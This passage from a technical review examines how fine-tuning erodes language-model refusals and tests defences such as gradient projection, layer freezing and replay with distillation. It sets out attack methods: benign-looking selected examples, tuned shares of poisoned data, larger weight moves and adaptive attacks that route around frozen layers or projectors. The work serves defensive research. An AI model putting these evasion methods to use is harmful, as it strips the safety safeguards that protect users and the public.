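where $\bar h$ is the average curvature of the old loss, $\|\Delta\theta\|$ is how far the weights move, and $\alpha$ measures how much worse the direction is than a random one. They followed $\alpha$ over the first 80 steps of training on the new task, and it stayed high throughout.

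After the old training, a few directions dominate the weight matrices. The new gradient for each layer combines the layer's inputs, which have passed forward through the earlier layers, with an error signal, which has passed back through the later ones. Both the inputs and the error signal end up concentrated in those few directions, as does the curvature of the old loss.

For a network of $L$ linear layers, each $d$ units wide, Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit at the first step:

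$$\alpha \gtrsim \frac{L\,d}{2r}.$$

Here $r$ is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the network still uses. With three layers, each 784 units wide, and an effective rank of 10, $\alpha$ is at least about 118. In a single layer, the relevant rank is the full width and the lower bound is one half, so the effect cannot arise in the linear models of Evron and colleagues. The derivation assumes that the new task is a random rotation of the old one, and a task designed to do damage could be worse.

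Ordinary null-space projection multiplies the gradient by $P$ on the input side. This removes the concentration that comes from earlier layers but not the part backpropagated from later ones. The first layer's inputs have not passed through any weights, so almost all of its concentration comes from later layers, and projection does not remove it. In the experiments, projection reduced $\alpha$ only from about 1,000 to about 100.

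The proposed remedy, backGP, adds a projector $B$ on the output side, making the update $BGP$. The provider builds $B$ from the old task's error signals so that it removes changes to a layer's output to which the old loss was sensitive. $B$ would be unnecessary if the null space on the input side were exact. In one experiment, a network learned CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, in 20 groups of classes in sequence. Adding backGP to a standard projection method cut the average loss of accuracy on earlier groups from 10.7 points to 0.9 and raised final accuracy from 82.9% to 90.3%. However, the network learned new tasks slightly less well with backGP, which lowered accuracy on each task just after training by between 1.7 and 3.4 points across three benchmarks.

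Those are good results for continual learning, but nobody in the experiments was trying to cause forgetting. Since the damage grows with $\alpha\|\Delta\theta\|^2$, an attacker can cancel out a tenfold cut in $\alpha$ by moving the weights $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2) times as far. A provider who relies on an approximate projection should therefore also limit how far the weights can move.

### Starting at a right angle to safety

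*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that avoiding the sensitive directions fails even with honest customers. Its Alignment Instability Condition has three parts. First, nearly all the curvature of the safety loss must lie in a few directions, found from the Fisher matrix, each with a curvature of at least $\lambda$. Second, the customer's gradient must start almost perpendicular to all of these directions. Third, the gradient must turn towards them by an amount $\gamma$ as the weights move.

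For small steps, the path of the weights is

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + \dots,$$

where $\nabla g$ describes how the gradient changes from place to place. The first term has no component in the sensitive directions. The second has one of length $\frac12\gamma t^2$, and moving that far raises the safety loss by at least

$$\tfrac12 \lambda \left(\tfrac12\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac18\lambda\gamma^2t^4.$$

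(*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* formally defines $\gamma$ to include the curvature, and under that definition the separate $\lambda$ drops out.) Growth with the fourth power of time means refusals hardly change at first and then weaken quickly, much as they do in many fine-tuning experiments.

This can happen with only two weights. Suppose $x$ matters for refusals and $y$ does not, so the safety loss is $\frac12\lambda x^2$, and an honest customer's loss is $-y - 2xy$. At the starting point $(0, 0)$, training moves only $y$. Once $y$ has grown, increasing $x$ also lowers the customer's loss, so training moves $x$ too. After a short time $t$, $y$ is about $t$ and $x$ about $t^2$, so the safety loss is about $\frac12\lambda t^4$.

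The gradient from the fraudster's data need not start at a right angle to the sensitive directions. If it has a component $a$ in those directions, then $x$ grows as $at$ and the loss as $\frac12\lambda a^2t^2$. With $\lambda = 100$ and $a = 1$, the fraudster has raised the safety loss by 0.5 at $t = 0.1$, compared with 0.005 for the honest customer. Springer and colleagues set this case aside as the more trivial one, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain accidents, but it is the main case for someone judging a safeguard against attack.

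The calculation describes training without projection. If the provider removes the $x$ part of every update, $x$ never moves, and in this example neither customer can damage refusals. A fixed projection fails only if the sensitive directions turn as the weights move. Springer and colleagues also make this point, and say that projections would have to track the turning. To add turning to the example, let the safety loss be $\frac12\lambda(x - y^2)^2$. The safe settings now lie along the curve $x = y^2$ instead of the line $x = 0$. At the starting point, $x$ is still the only sensitive direction.

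The table shows how the safety loss grows at first in each case. The harmful data pushes $x$ at rate $a$ and $y$ at rate 1.

| Safe settings | Customer's data | No projection | Projection fixed at the start | Projection recomputed at every small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Honest | $\frac12\lambda t^4$ | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line | Harmful | $\frac12\lambda a^2t^2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Curve | Honest | $\frac12\lambda t^8$ | $\frac12\lambda t^4$ | 0 |
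| Curve | Harmful | $\frac12\lambda a^2t^2$ | $\frac12\lambda t^4$ | 0 |

On the curve, a fixed projection slows the fraudster but makes things worse for the honest customer, because it stops $x$ from following $y$ along the safe settings. Recomputing the projection works in every row, but it requires stored examples throughout training and finds only the sensitive directions that those examples reveal.

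The third row also conflicts with the theorem, because all three conditions hold there, yet without projection the loss grows as $t^8$, not $t^4$. The printed proof subtracts a remainder of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than the $t^4$ term it is meant to establish. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to turn, but only if the turning is weak compared with $\gamma$, which it isn't in the curved example. The claim that degradation is "structurally inevitable" under the three conditions is therefore too strong, though it still seems reasonable to expect $t^4$ growth where the sensitive directions turn slowly.

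A June 2026 follow-up by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, listed under the apparently unrelated title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, keeps the three conditions and the fourth-power law. But it concludes only that static first-order protection "can fail" when the conditions hold, whereas the February paper calls current defences fundamentally insufficient.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested whether the curvature is concentrated and whether movement in the sensitive directions accompanies harm, but they did not measure $\gamma$, check the fourth-power law or test a projection defence. They estimated the Fisher matrix from the gradients of 100 safe answers, compressed to 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. However, if each answer contributes one gradient, such a matrix can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero,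 so it would have looked concentrated in any case.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. For each fine-tuned model they computed an overlap score, which multiplies the weight changes by the Fisher matrix in the same way as the EWC penalty does, but with the interactions between weights included. These are the harmfulness grades when all the weights were trainable:

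| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to do damage | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

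The overlap score separated the bad advice and the openly harmful data from the ordinary datasets, but it did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples, which other researchers had picked by comparing gradients on an older Llama model. On LLaMA-3.2, these 100 ordinary-looking examples did about as much harm as the bad advice. A provider who screened customers by overlap score could miss this attack, which also gets past a content filter.

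The score did not track harm in runs that trained only small adapters, which is how many customers fine-tune. Two of the adapter runs on LLaMA-3.2 also ended with a grade of 1.10, just below the original 1.11, so fine-tuning does not always erode refusals noticeably. The score can only be computed from the finished weight changes, so the provider has to run the job before judging it.

Guo and colleagues similarly conclude from their own Fisher estimates that the drift in refusals depends on both how sharp the leading directions are and how far training moves along them. Like the overlap score, this result describes local damage from a given run and doesn't limit what another dataset could do.

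### Does safety have directions of its own?

Gradient projection is worth using only if the provider can block the directions that matter for refusals and still leave the customer enough other directions for fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about whether the directions can be separated this way.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a distinct safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment, or before and after training on safe answers alone, and extracted its main directions. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change that lay in those directions. Compared with keeping a random part of equal size, this made the mathematics models better at mathematics and the harmful models more harmful.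 Any training seems to have a strong effect in these directions.

In another experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mix of 20% harmful data and 80% mathematics, then removed the supposed safety directions from the weight change. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing these directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the weight changes from safety training, harmful training and useful training. The safety and harmful changes were never the pair that overlapped most, which they should be if safety had its own region.

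GuardSpace and AsFT are on the other side. AsFT treats the safe weights as a narrow basin along the direction from the unaligned model to the aligned one, and penalises movement away from that direction. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues are evidence against this basin, because harmful updates confined to the main alignment directions stayed harmful. They are weaker evidence against GuardSpace, which assumes less. It needs directions in which a layer can change without affecting its outputs on harmful prompts, whether or not those prompts share other directions with useful ones. GuardSpace's low harmful score and slightly better accuracy suggest that enough of these directions remained for the tasks tested.

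The two sides also differ in when they project. Ponkshe and colleagues project after training, removing part of the weight change that the rest may have depended on. GuardSpace projects during training, so later updates may still fit the customer's task in another way. A fair test would apply both methods to the same subspace.

Findings about the model's internal states also seem to conflict. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions, yet the classifiers of Cao and colleagues separated the two in every fine-tuned model. These findings can both be true, because two groups of prompts may vary along the same hundred directions and still differ in their average along one of them. That difference is enough for a classifier but leaves little for a projector to isolate.

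Where such structure exists, it may not last through fine-tuning. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* studies guard models, which check other models' inputs and outputs for harm. It computes safety directions in each layer from the difference between internal states on harmful and harmless text, then tracks them through fine-tuning on benign data. In one model, Granite Guardian, the structure disappeared and the refusal rate fell from 85% to zero. A projector computed before that fine-tuning would have ended up protecting directions that no longer separated harmful from harmless text, unless the projection itself had preserved them.

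| Work | Where the directions come from | What it tested | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Weight change from alignment or safety training | Projection of the finished weight change | Fixed harmful data, alone or as 20% of a mixture |
| Zhang and colleagues | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | Projection during training | Fixed data, up to 20% of it unsafe |
| Springer and colleagues | Fisher matrix on safe answers | Overlap with weight changes, without a defence | Fixed data, one set selected in advance on another model |
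| *When Safety Geometry Collapses* | Internal states on harmful and harmless text | Change during fine-tuning, without a defence | None |

None of these attackers knew the projector and chose data to get around it, as an adaptive attacker would. A customer of a hosted service would not have the projector but could guess much about it. Zhang and colleagues give AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, as an example source of the stored prompts. The obvious attack is to train on requests whose internal representations differ as much as possible from those on the list, for instance requests written in another language or embedded in a long story. The obedient persona of Qi and colleagues might also work. Its examples include a system prompt that no stored example contains, so the model could learn to comply whenever that prompt appears while answering every stored request exactly as before.

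## Test frozen layers and neurons against an attacker who knows which they are

Freezing is the limiting case of consolidation. It is equivalent to setting EWC's importance values $F_i$ to infinity for the weights that must stay fixed and to zero for the rest, which then move as in ordinary fine-tuning. In practice, the provider leaves the frozen weights out of every update, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune and training needs no stored refusals.

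Let $\theta_S^*$ be the frozen weights and $\theta_R$ the remaining ones. Fine-tuning then solves

$$\min_{\theta_R} L_{\text{new}}(\theta_S^*, \theta_R).$$

No dataset can alter the frozen weights $\theta_S^*$, however long training lasts, but this protects refusals only if training cannot find values of the remaining weights $\theta_R$ that make the model comply. Freezing therefore assumes that training can change a behaviour only through the weights where researchers located it. Like consolidation and projection, it also requires the provider to run the training, unless hardware or the provider protects the frozen weights after release.

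Freezing guarantees slightly more if the frozen weights form the model's first layers. Each layer passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. If the first 18 layers are frozen, the hidden state that reaches the nineteenth is the same as before fine-tuning for every possible text, whereas null-space projection achieves this only for stored inputs. But the later layers can still learn to use that state differently.

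### How researchers choose what to freeze

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for individual weights that matter for refusals and for little else. They gave each weight $w$ the score

$$\left| w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|,$$

averaged over a set of examples. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed the scores once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then kept the weights that ranked high on the first and not on the second. Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised attack success from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

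That looks like a good list of weights to protect. Wei and colleagues froze larger and larger shares of the weights that mattered most for safety, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Alpaca examples. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
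| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

They judged freezing effective only when fine-tuning used ten examples and more than half of the weights were frozen. They suggest this is because fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

Li and Kim (2024) are more optimistic in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They looked for whole neurons instead of single weights, which may account for some of their disagreement with Wei and colleagues. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the 1.4% of units that served only safety raised average attack success from 15.5% to 86.5%. They report that freezing 7.5% of the model's components preserved its safety while it adapted to new tasks. This is what the school needs, but it is weak evidence that freezing would stop the fraudster.

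A third approach freezes entire layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) identifies a band of middle layers as crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, the search begins by comparing hidden states for pairs of questions. In the middle layers, the hidden states of a normal and a malicious question start to differ more than those of two normal questions. The researchers then adjust the edges of the band by scaling up its weights and checking how often the model refuses harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the band runs from layer 6 to layer 12. Freezing it during fine-tuning, a method called SPPFT, preserved much more of the model's safety than full fine-tuning did.

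### Where refusals come back

Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, 2026) tested the assumption behind these methods on six chat models. They first removed the models' refusals by training a small adapter on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Then they examined at which depth they could make an attacked model refuse again.

Lee and colleagues ran the original and the attacked model on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's hidden state with the original's, both while it read the request and at every step of its answer. The attacked model's remaining layers then finished the computation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, doing this at layer 12 restored the refusal rate to at most 5%, but doing it at layer 15 restored it to between 77% and 91% (counting layers from 0). Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the first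 measured layer at which refusals recover to at least half of their maximum. As a control, they inserted the original model's hidden state for a harmless request. This produced at most 10% refusals, so inserting another model's hidden state does not by itself make the model refuse.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a restored state has already passed through clean versions of everything below it. Recovery at layer 15 therefore means the damage that matters could be anywhere in layers 0 to 15, so the natural defence is to freeze all of them. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 (18 of the model's 32) because the transition had appeared at about layer 17 in another set of runs.

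### The attack with those layers frozen

They repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, training only the layers above the frozen part. Llama's refusal rate fell from 92–96% to 0–1%, just as it had with nothing frozen. Freezing the other five models up to roughly their own transition depths protected them no better. The ranges cover three runs per model, and a second model, Llama-Guard, classified whether answers were unsafe.

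| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack, with freeze | Unsafe answers, no freeze | Unsafe answers, with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
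| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

The last two columns are the best evidence in favour of freezing. Unsafe answers became less common on all six models, and freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no such effect. The drop was not due to gibberish. Of 1,800 answers from the frozen runs, 535 were neither refusals nor unsafe, compared with 131 without the freeze. Two thirds of the 535 contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the attacked Llama replied that creating one is highly illegal and unethical. Counting only refusals therefore understates how much the freeze helped. Still, about nine in ten of Llama's answers remained unsafe.

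The attacker hardly needs to know which layers are frozen. Gradient descent adjusts whichever weights are not frozen, so a customer who uploads the same 100 examples to a hosted service automatically runs the restricted attack. A provider would gain little by keeping the list of frozen layers secret.

Lee and colleagues also tested the bands from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* on the four models for which that paper reports them. After full fine-tuning on harmful examples, refusal rates were between 0% and 19%, and they could not distinguish the published band from an equally wide band higher up in any of the four models. They write that the original evaluation used backdoor or ordinary instruction data, though Baek's slides also list a harmful-data attack. The two sets of results may differ because of the data, the amount of training or the way each team scored the answers.

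Repeating the side-by-side procedure on the newly attacked models showed where the damage had moved. Lee and colleagues did this most thoroughly on Llama, where they tested frozen regions of several sizes.

| Layers frozen | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

Some of this movement is unavoidable. The original and attacked models are identical in the frozen layers, so swapping hidden states there changes nothing, and only swaps in higher layers can bring refusals back. But the freeze only required the transition to move to layer 18, and it moved about ten layers past that. On the other five models, it moved to between two and nine layers above the frozen part.

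Freezing even more layers mostly fails too. On four of the six models, training a single layer at the top brought refusals down to 13% or less. The two OLMo models were exceptions. OLMo-2-13B still refused 90% to 96% of requests and gave no unsafe answers, so the freeze protected it against this attack, although an honest customer can presumably teach a model much less through one layer. When the bottom four layers were left trainable, the attack succeeded on all six models, with refusals between 0% and 32% and at least half of the answers unsafe. This is a problem for any defence that freezes only a band in the middle.

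### Locating a behaviour and defending it

Patching, or swapping internal states, shows where in a model a repair works after one particular attack. Freezing that part protects the model only if every successful attack has to change it.

Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a harmful request are

$$z = 7 - a - b,$$

where $a$ is the push towards compliance from changes in the lower layers and $b$ the push from changes in the upper ones. Before the attack both are zero and the model refuses 99.9% of the time. Unrestricted fine-tuning ends at $a = 10$ and $b = 4$, so $z = -7$ and the model almost always complies. Restoring the lower layers gives $z = 3$, or 95% refusals, while restoring the upper ones gives $z = -3$, or 5%. Patching correctly locates most of the damage in the lower layers.

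The provider now freezes the lower layers, so $a$ stays at zero. The attacker's loss still falls as $b$ grows, and training continues until $b = 14$ and $z = -7$ again. The first attack depended on the change in the lower layers, since undoing it restored refusals, but this attack succeeds without that change. Training used the lower path in the first attack because it lowered the loss faster.

The measurements on Llama fit this explanation quite well. The unrestricted attack also changed layers 18 to 31, but not enough to prevent refusals once the lower layers' output was restored. As Lee and colleagues froze more of the model, the average change in each unfrozen part rose to 1.57 times its size in the unrestricted attack. However, the effects of real layers do not simply add up, and the changes to the upper layers may have worked partly by interacting with the damaged states from the lower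 layers.

Patching can also miss components that matter, even before anyone attacks the defence. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish inserting clean states into a corrupted run, which tests whether those states are sufficient to restore a behaviour, from inserting corrupted states into a clean run, which tests whether the clean states were necessary. Suppose refusing requires components A and B, and both are broken in the corrupted run. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still broken. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a search that restores components one at a time can therefore discard A as irrelevant and keep only B. If a provider then froze only B, an attacker could still stop the refusals by breaking A.

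Testing in the opposite direction, by inserting the attacked model's state into the original, can miss both A and B if either is enough for a refusal, because corrupting only one changes nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore checked the relocated damage on Llama in both directions. Inserting the attacked model's state into the original at layer 28 cut refusals from at least 93% to zero, whereas inserting a state from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left them at 78% or more. This confirmed that the damage had moved to the upper layers. Running both tests shows a provider more reliably where a given attack does its damage, but it doesn't rule out a different attack.

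Freezing layers chosen because they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones also does not ensure that the model will refuse the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues found that simple classifiers could still separate the two after the attack, much as Cao and colleagues had found after benign fine-tuning. But the classifiers worked almost as well in base models that had never had safety training. The ability to recognise harmful requests seems to come largely from pretraining, and a model can keep it even if its later layers no longer turn it into a refusal.

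### Five harmful examples and fifteen

Freezing does help when there is little harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama refused 91% to 96% of requests with the freeze and at most 5% without it. The freeze still worked at ten examples but had failed by twenty-five. On OLMo-2-7B it still worked at twenty-five, while Tulu and Qwen kept only some of their refusals. Yi kept most of its refusals at ten, but freezing layers at the other end of the model worked nearly as well, so the location of the frozen layers probably mattered little.

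The two-path example suggests why. Freezing closes the faster path but leaves the slower one open, so it offers only weak resistance. A short attack may not get far enough along the slower path to succeed.

A provider is more likely to see a few harmful examples mixed into ordinary data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples and tested three proportions of harmful data.

| Harmful share | Refusals, no freeze | Refusals, layers 0–17 frozen | Unsafe answers, layers 0–17 frozen |
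|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 64–86% |

When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model also learned the customer's task. Its loss on unseen ordinary answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the freeze, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 without it. The freeze would be a useful safeguard for the school whose old forum posts include a few dangerous ones. But the fraudster chooses the share of harmful examples, and can raise it from 5% to 15% by replacing ten harmless examples with letters.

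These results also don't show that 5% is a safe limit. Every mixture contained 100 examples, so 5% meant five harmful ones, and the freeze also withstood five with no harmless data at all. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, an honest user's dataset of 10,000 examples with 1% contamination could be worse than the one in the table, because it contains 100 harmful examples. Several fine-tuning jobs in a row could also get past the freeze, since changes in the trainable layers would probably add up.

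### Lee and colleagues' five checks

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair applied after training, which removes the two largest directions of change from each weight matrix. After short attacks that trained only part of each layer, the repair brought refusals back to between 76% and 100% on four models. On Llama, only about a third of the original refusals remained after the repair when the attack trained all the main weight matrices for eight passes instead of three, and none remained after an attack that spread the change over more directions. They use the failures of freezing and repair to derive five checks for any defence based on a location in the model.

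1. Tell the attacker about the defence. Both the freeze and the repair ended at 0% refusals on Llama when the attack took them into account.
2. Report a range instead of a single result. Llama's freeze held at five harmful examples and failed at 100.
3. Test harmless requests as well. One repair returned Qwen's refusals to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.
4. Compare the defence with a control that does as much without using the location. For a freeze, this means freezing equally many layers elsewhere. For a repair that projected each change onto directions associated with alignment, simply shrinking the change by the same amount worked equally well against the adaptive attacks.
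5. Give the defender something to observe that reveals a failure. A detector based on how the weight changes were spread caught only 3 of 14 cases in which the repair had failed, and missed ten ordinary fine-tuning runs.

A provider that freezes layers can meet the last requirement more directly by testing the finished model for harmful answers, as Microsoft does. The provider should score refusals and harmfulness separately, because the two measures gave conflicting results for about a tenth of the answers that Lee and colleagues collected. For instance, the attacked Qwen with one trainable layer refused at most 10% of requests, yet Llama-Guard rated no more than 3% of its answers unsafe.

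## Test rehearsal and distillation on poisoned training data

Freezing some weights fails because training can still produce the same harmful answers by changing the others. Rehearsal leaves all the weights free but also trains the model to keep refusing a stored set of harmful requests. It works only if the provider runs the training, so the attacker here is a customer of a hosted service who controls only the data.

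### Three losses

Plain replay trains on the customer's examples and the stored ones together. Let $D_{\text{user}}$ be the customer's data, $B$ a buffer of harmful requests with refusals, and $\ell$ the usual loss on an answer. The provider minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{user}}}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for the request $x$ and $\beta$ sets how much the stored refusals count.

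Dark experience replay (DER) comes from Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. It adds distillation, which means training a model to reproduce another model's outputs. For each stored request the provider also keeps $z$, the list of scores from which the safety-trained model calculates its probabilities. If $h_\theta(x)$ are the current model's scores, the loss is

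$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{user}}}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\big[\|h_\theta(x) - z\|^2\big].$$

A variant called DER++ includes both the replay and distillation terms. The original method fills the buffer during training with a random sample of the incoming data. Alssum and colleagues instead fill it with refusals before the customer's data arrives. This is much safer against an attacker, because with the original method the provider would store some of the attacker's examples and rehearse them in later jobs.

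Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no examples. It compares the new model with the old one on the customer's own requests. In the version for language models, $g_\theta(x)$ is the model's last hidden state and the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{user}}}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{user}}}\big[\|g_\theta(x) - g_{\text{safe}}(x)\|^2\big].$$

This is convenient for a provider with no safety data, but it lets the customer choose the requests used in the comparison.

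Replay should be more robust than the methods in the previous sections because it trains the protected behaviour directly. EWC penalises changes to the weights and freezing restricts which changes are possible, but either can fail to protect refusals if its constraint is a poor proxy for refusing. For the model that refuses with log-odds of 7, the gradient of the loss on a stored refusal is only 0.0009 at the start, but it rises to 0.5 when the model refuses half the time and almost 1 when it nearly always complies. The correction therefore grows with the damage, while EWC's importance values stay at their small initial level. A-GEM also uses stored refusals, but it only removes the part of an update that would raise their loss, so it does not repair any damage that still occurs.

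Replay still relies on one stand-in. The stored requests have to represent every harmful request that somebody might later make.

### Ten per cent poison

Alssum and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of how well these methods preserve refusals. They safety-trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that sound harmful. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 5,000 sentences from film reviews (SST2) or 10,000 programming tasks. The buffer was 5% of the size of the customer's data, or 250 examples for mathematics and reviews and 500 for programming. In the poisoned runs, a tenth of the customer's data was harmful requests with compliant answers, taken from the public dataset BeaverTails.

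The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The last three methods are earlier safeguards for fine-tuning. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the data, Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety data, and SafeLoRA projects the weight changes onto directions associated with alignment.

| Method | Maths, benign | Maths, 10% poison | Reviews, benign | Reviews, 10% poison | Code, benign | Code, 10% poison |
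|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 6.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | – | 1.6 | – | 8.7 | – |
| MagMax (merges models after training) | 16.0 | – | 2.2 | – | 9.3 | – |
| Refresh (replay with an unlearning step) | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – | 0.0 | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
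| SafeInstr | – | 5.8 | – | 6.4 | – | 7.2 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | – | 6.6 | – | 1.2 |
| SafeLoRA | – | 24.4 | – | 72.4 | – | 35.5 |

Fine-tuning on film reviews does almost no harm by itself, but when 10% of the data is poisoned, the attack success rate rises to 78.3%, slightly higher than with poisoned mathematics. Tests on benign data alone would also have been misleading about A-GEM. It was nearly as good as DER on benign data, but poison raised its attack success rate on mathematics from 0.9% to 16.6%. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between refusing and complying, which produces gradients that point in opposite directions and that projection handles badly. The result also fits how A-GEM works, since it removes the part of an update that conflicts with the safety data but doesn't train the model back towards refusing.

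The LwF row looks odd. All three of its attack success rates are the same with and without poison, to the first decimal, and this may be a reporting slip. LwF did work reasonably well on two other models, where the attack success rate was 12.5% (Mistral-7B) and 11.1% (Gemma-2B), so the low figures for Llama are not implausible. But they don't last when the share of poison rises. This is what happened on the mathematics data:

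| Method | No poison | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Alssum and colleagues attribute LwF's collapse to the difficulty of distilling a model on data very unlike its training data. The loss gives no obvious reason for a jump between 10% and 20%. Every harmful request adds both a harmful answer and a penalty for moving away from the safe model, so their proportion stays the same however many requests there are. A provider who tested LwF at no higher than 10% would have badly misjudged it.

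DER clearly outperformed the other continual-learning methods. It also worked on the other two models, reducing attack success from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma. Lisa did better than DER on Gemma (0.6%) but worse on Mistral (19.5%).

However, the harmful examples came from existing data, and nobody tailored them to the defence. The experiment therefore tests contamination, including quite heavy contamination, and an attacker who doesn't know or care how the provider trains.

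### What the protection costs

On benign data, DER lowered accuracy in mathematics from 24.8% to 22.0% and the score on a programming test from 20.7% to 18.9%. Other methods sometimes lowered performance much more. EWC reduced the programming score to 8.5%, so its fairly low attack success rate there came from a model that had learned little of the customer's task. Refresh lowered accuracy on film reviews by eight points. LwF lowered Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 49.8% to 36.6%, while DER lowered it only to 48.2%.

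The larger cost is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. Alssum and colleagues measured it after the poisoned runs on three sets of such requests:

| Method | Maths accuracy | Over-refusal, maths | Over-refusal, reviews | Over-refusal, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 22.4% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| LwF | 20.4% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| DER | 20.8% | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
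| Lisa | 20.0% | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

The comparison leaves out the safety-trained model, so some of these refusals may predate the fine-tuning. A model that complies with nearly everything will refuse few harmless requests, so a safe model should not have to match the 1.3% rate.

### Learning refusals or copying the old model

DER could work because the model sees harmful requests again during training, or because it has to match the old model's outputs. In October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated these explanations by turning the replay term and the distillation term on and off independently. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in sequence, with 5,000 examples for each task. They used the same 500-example buffer throughout, with 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless ones paired with helpful answers.

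These are averages over three orders of the tasks. Over-refusal is the share of refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of particularly misleading harmless requests.

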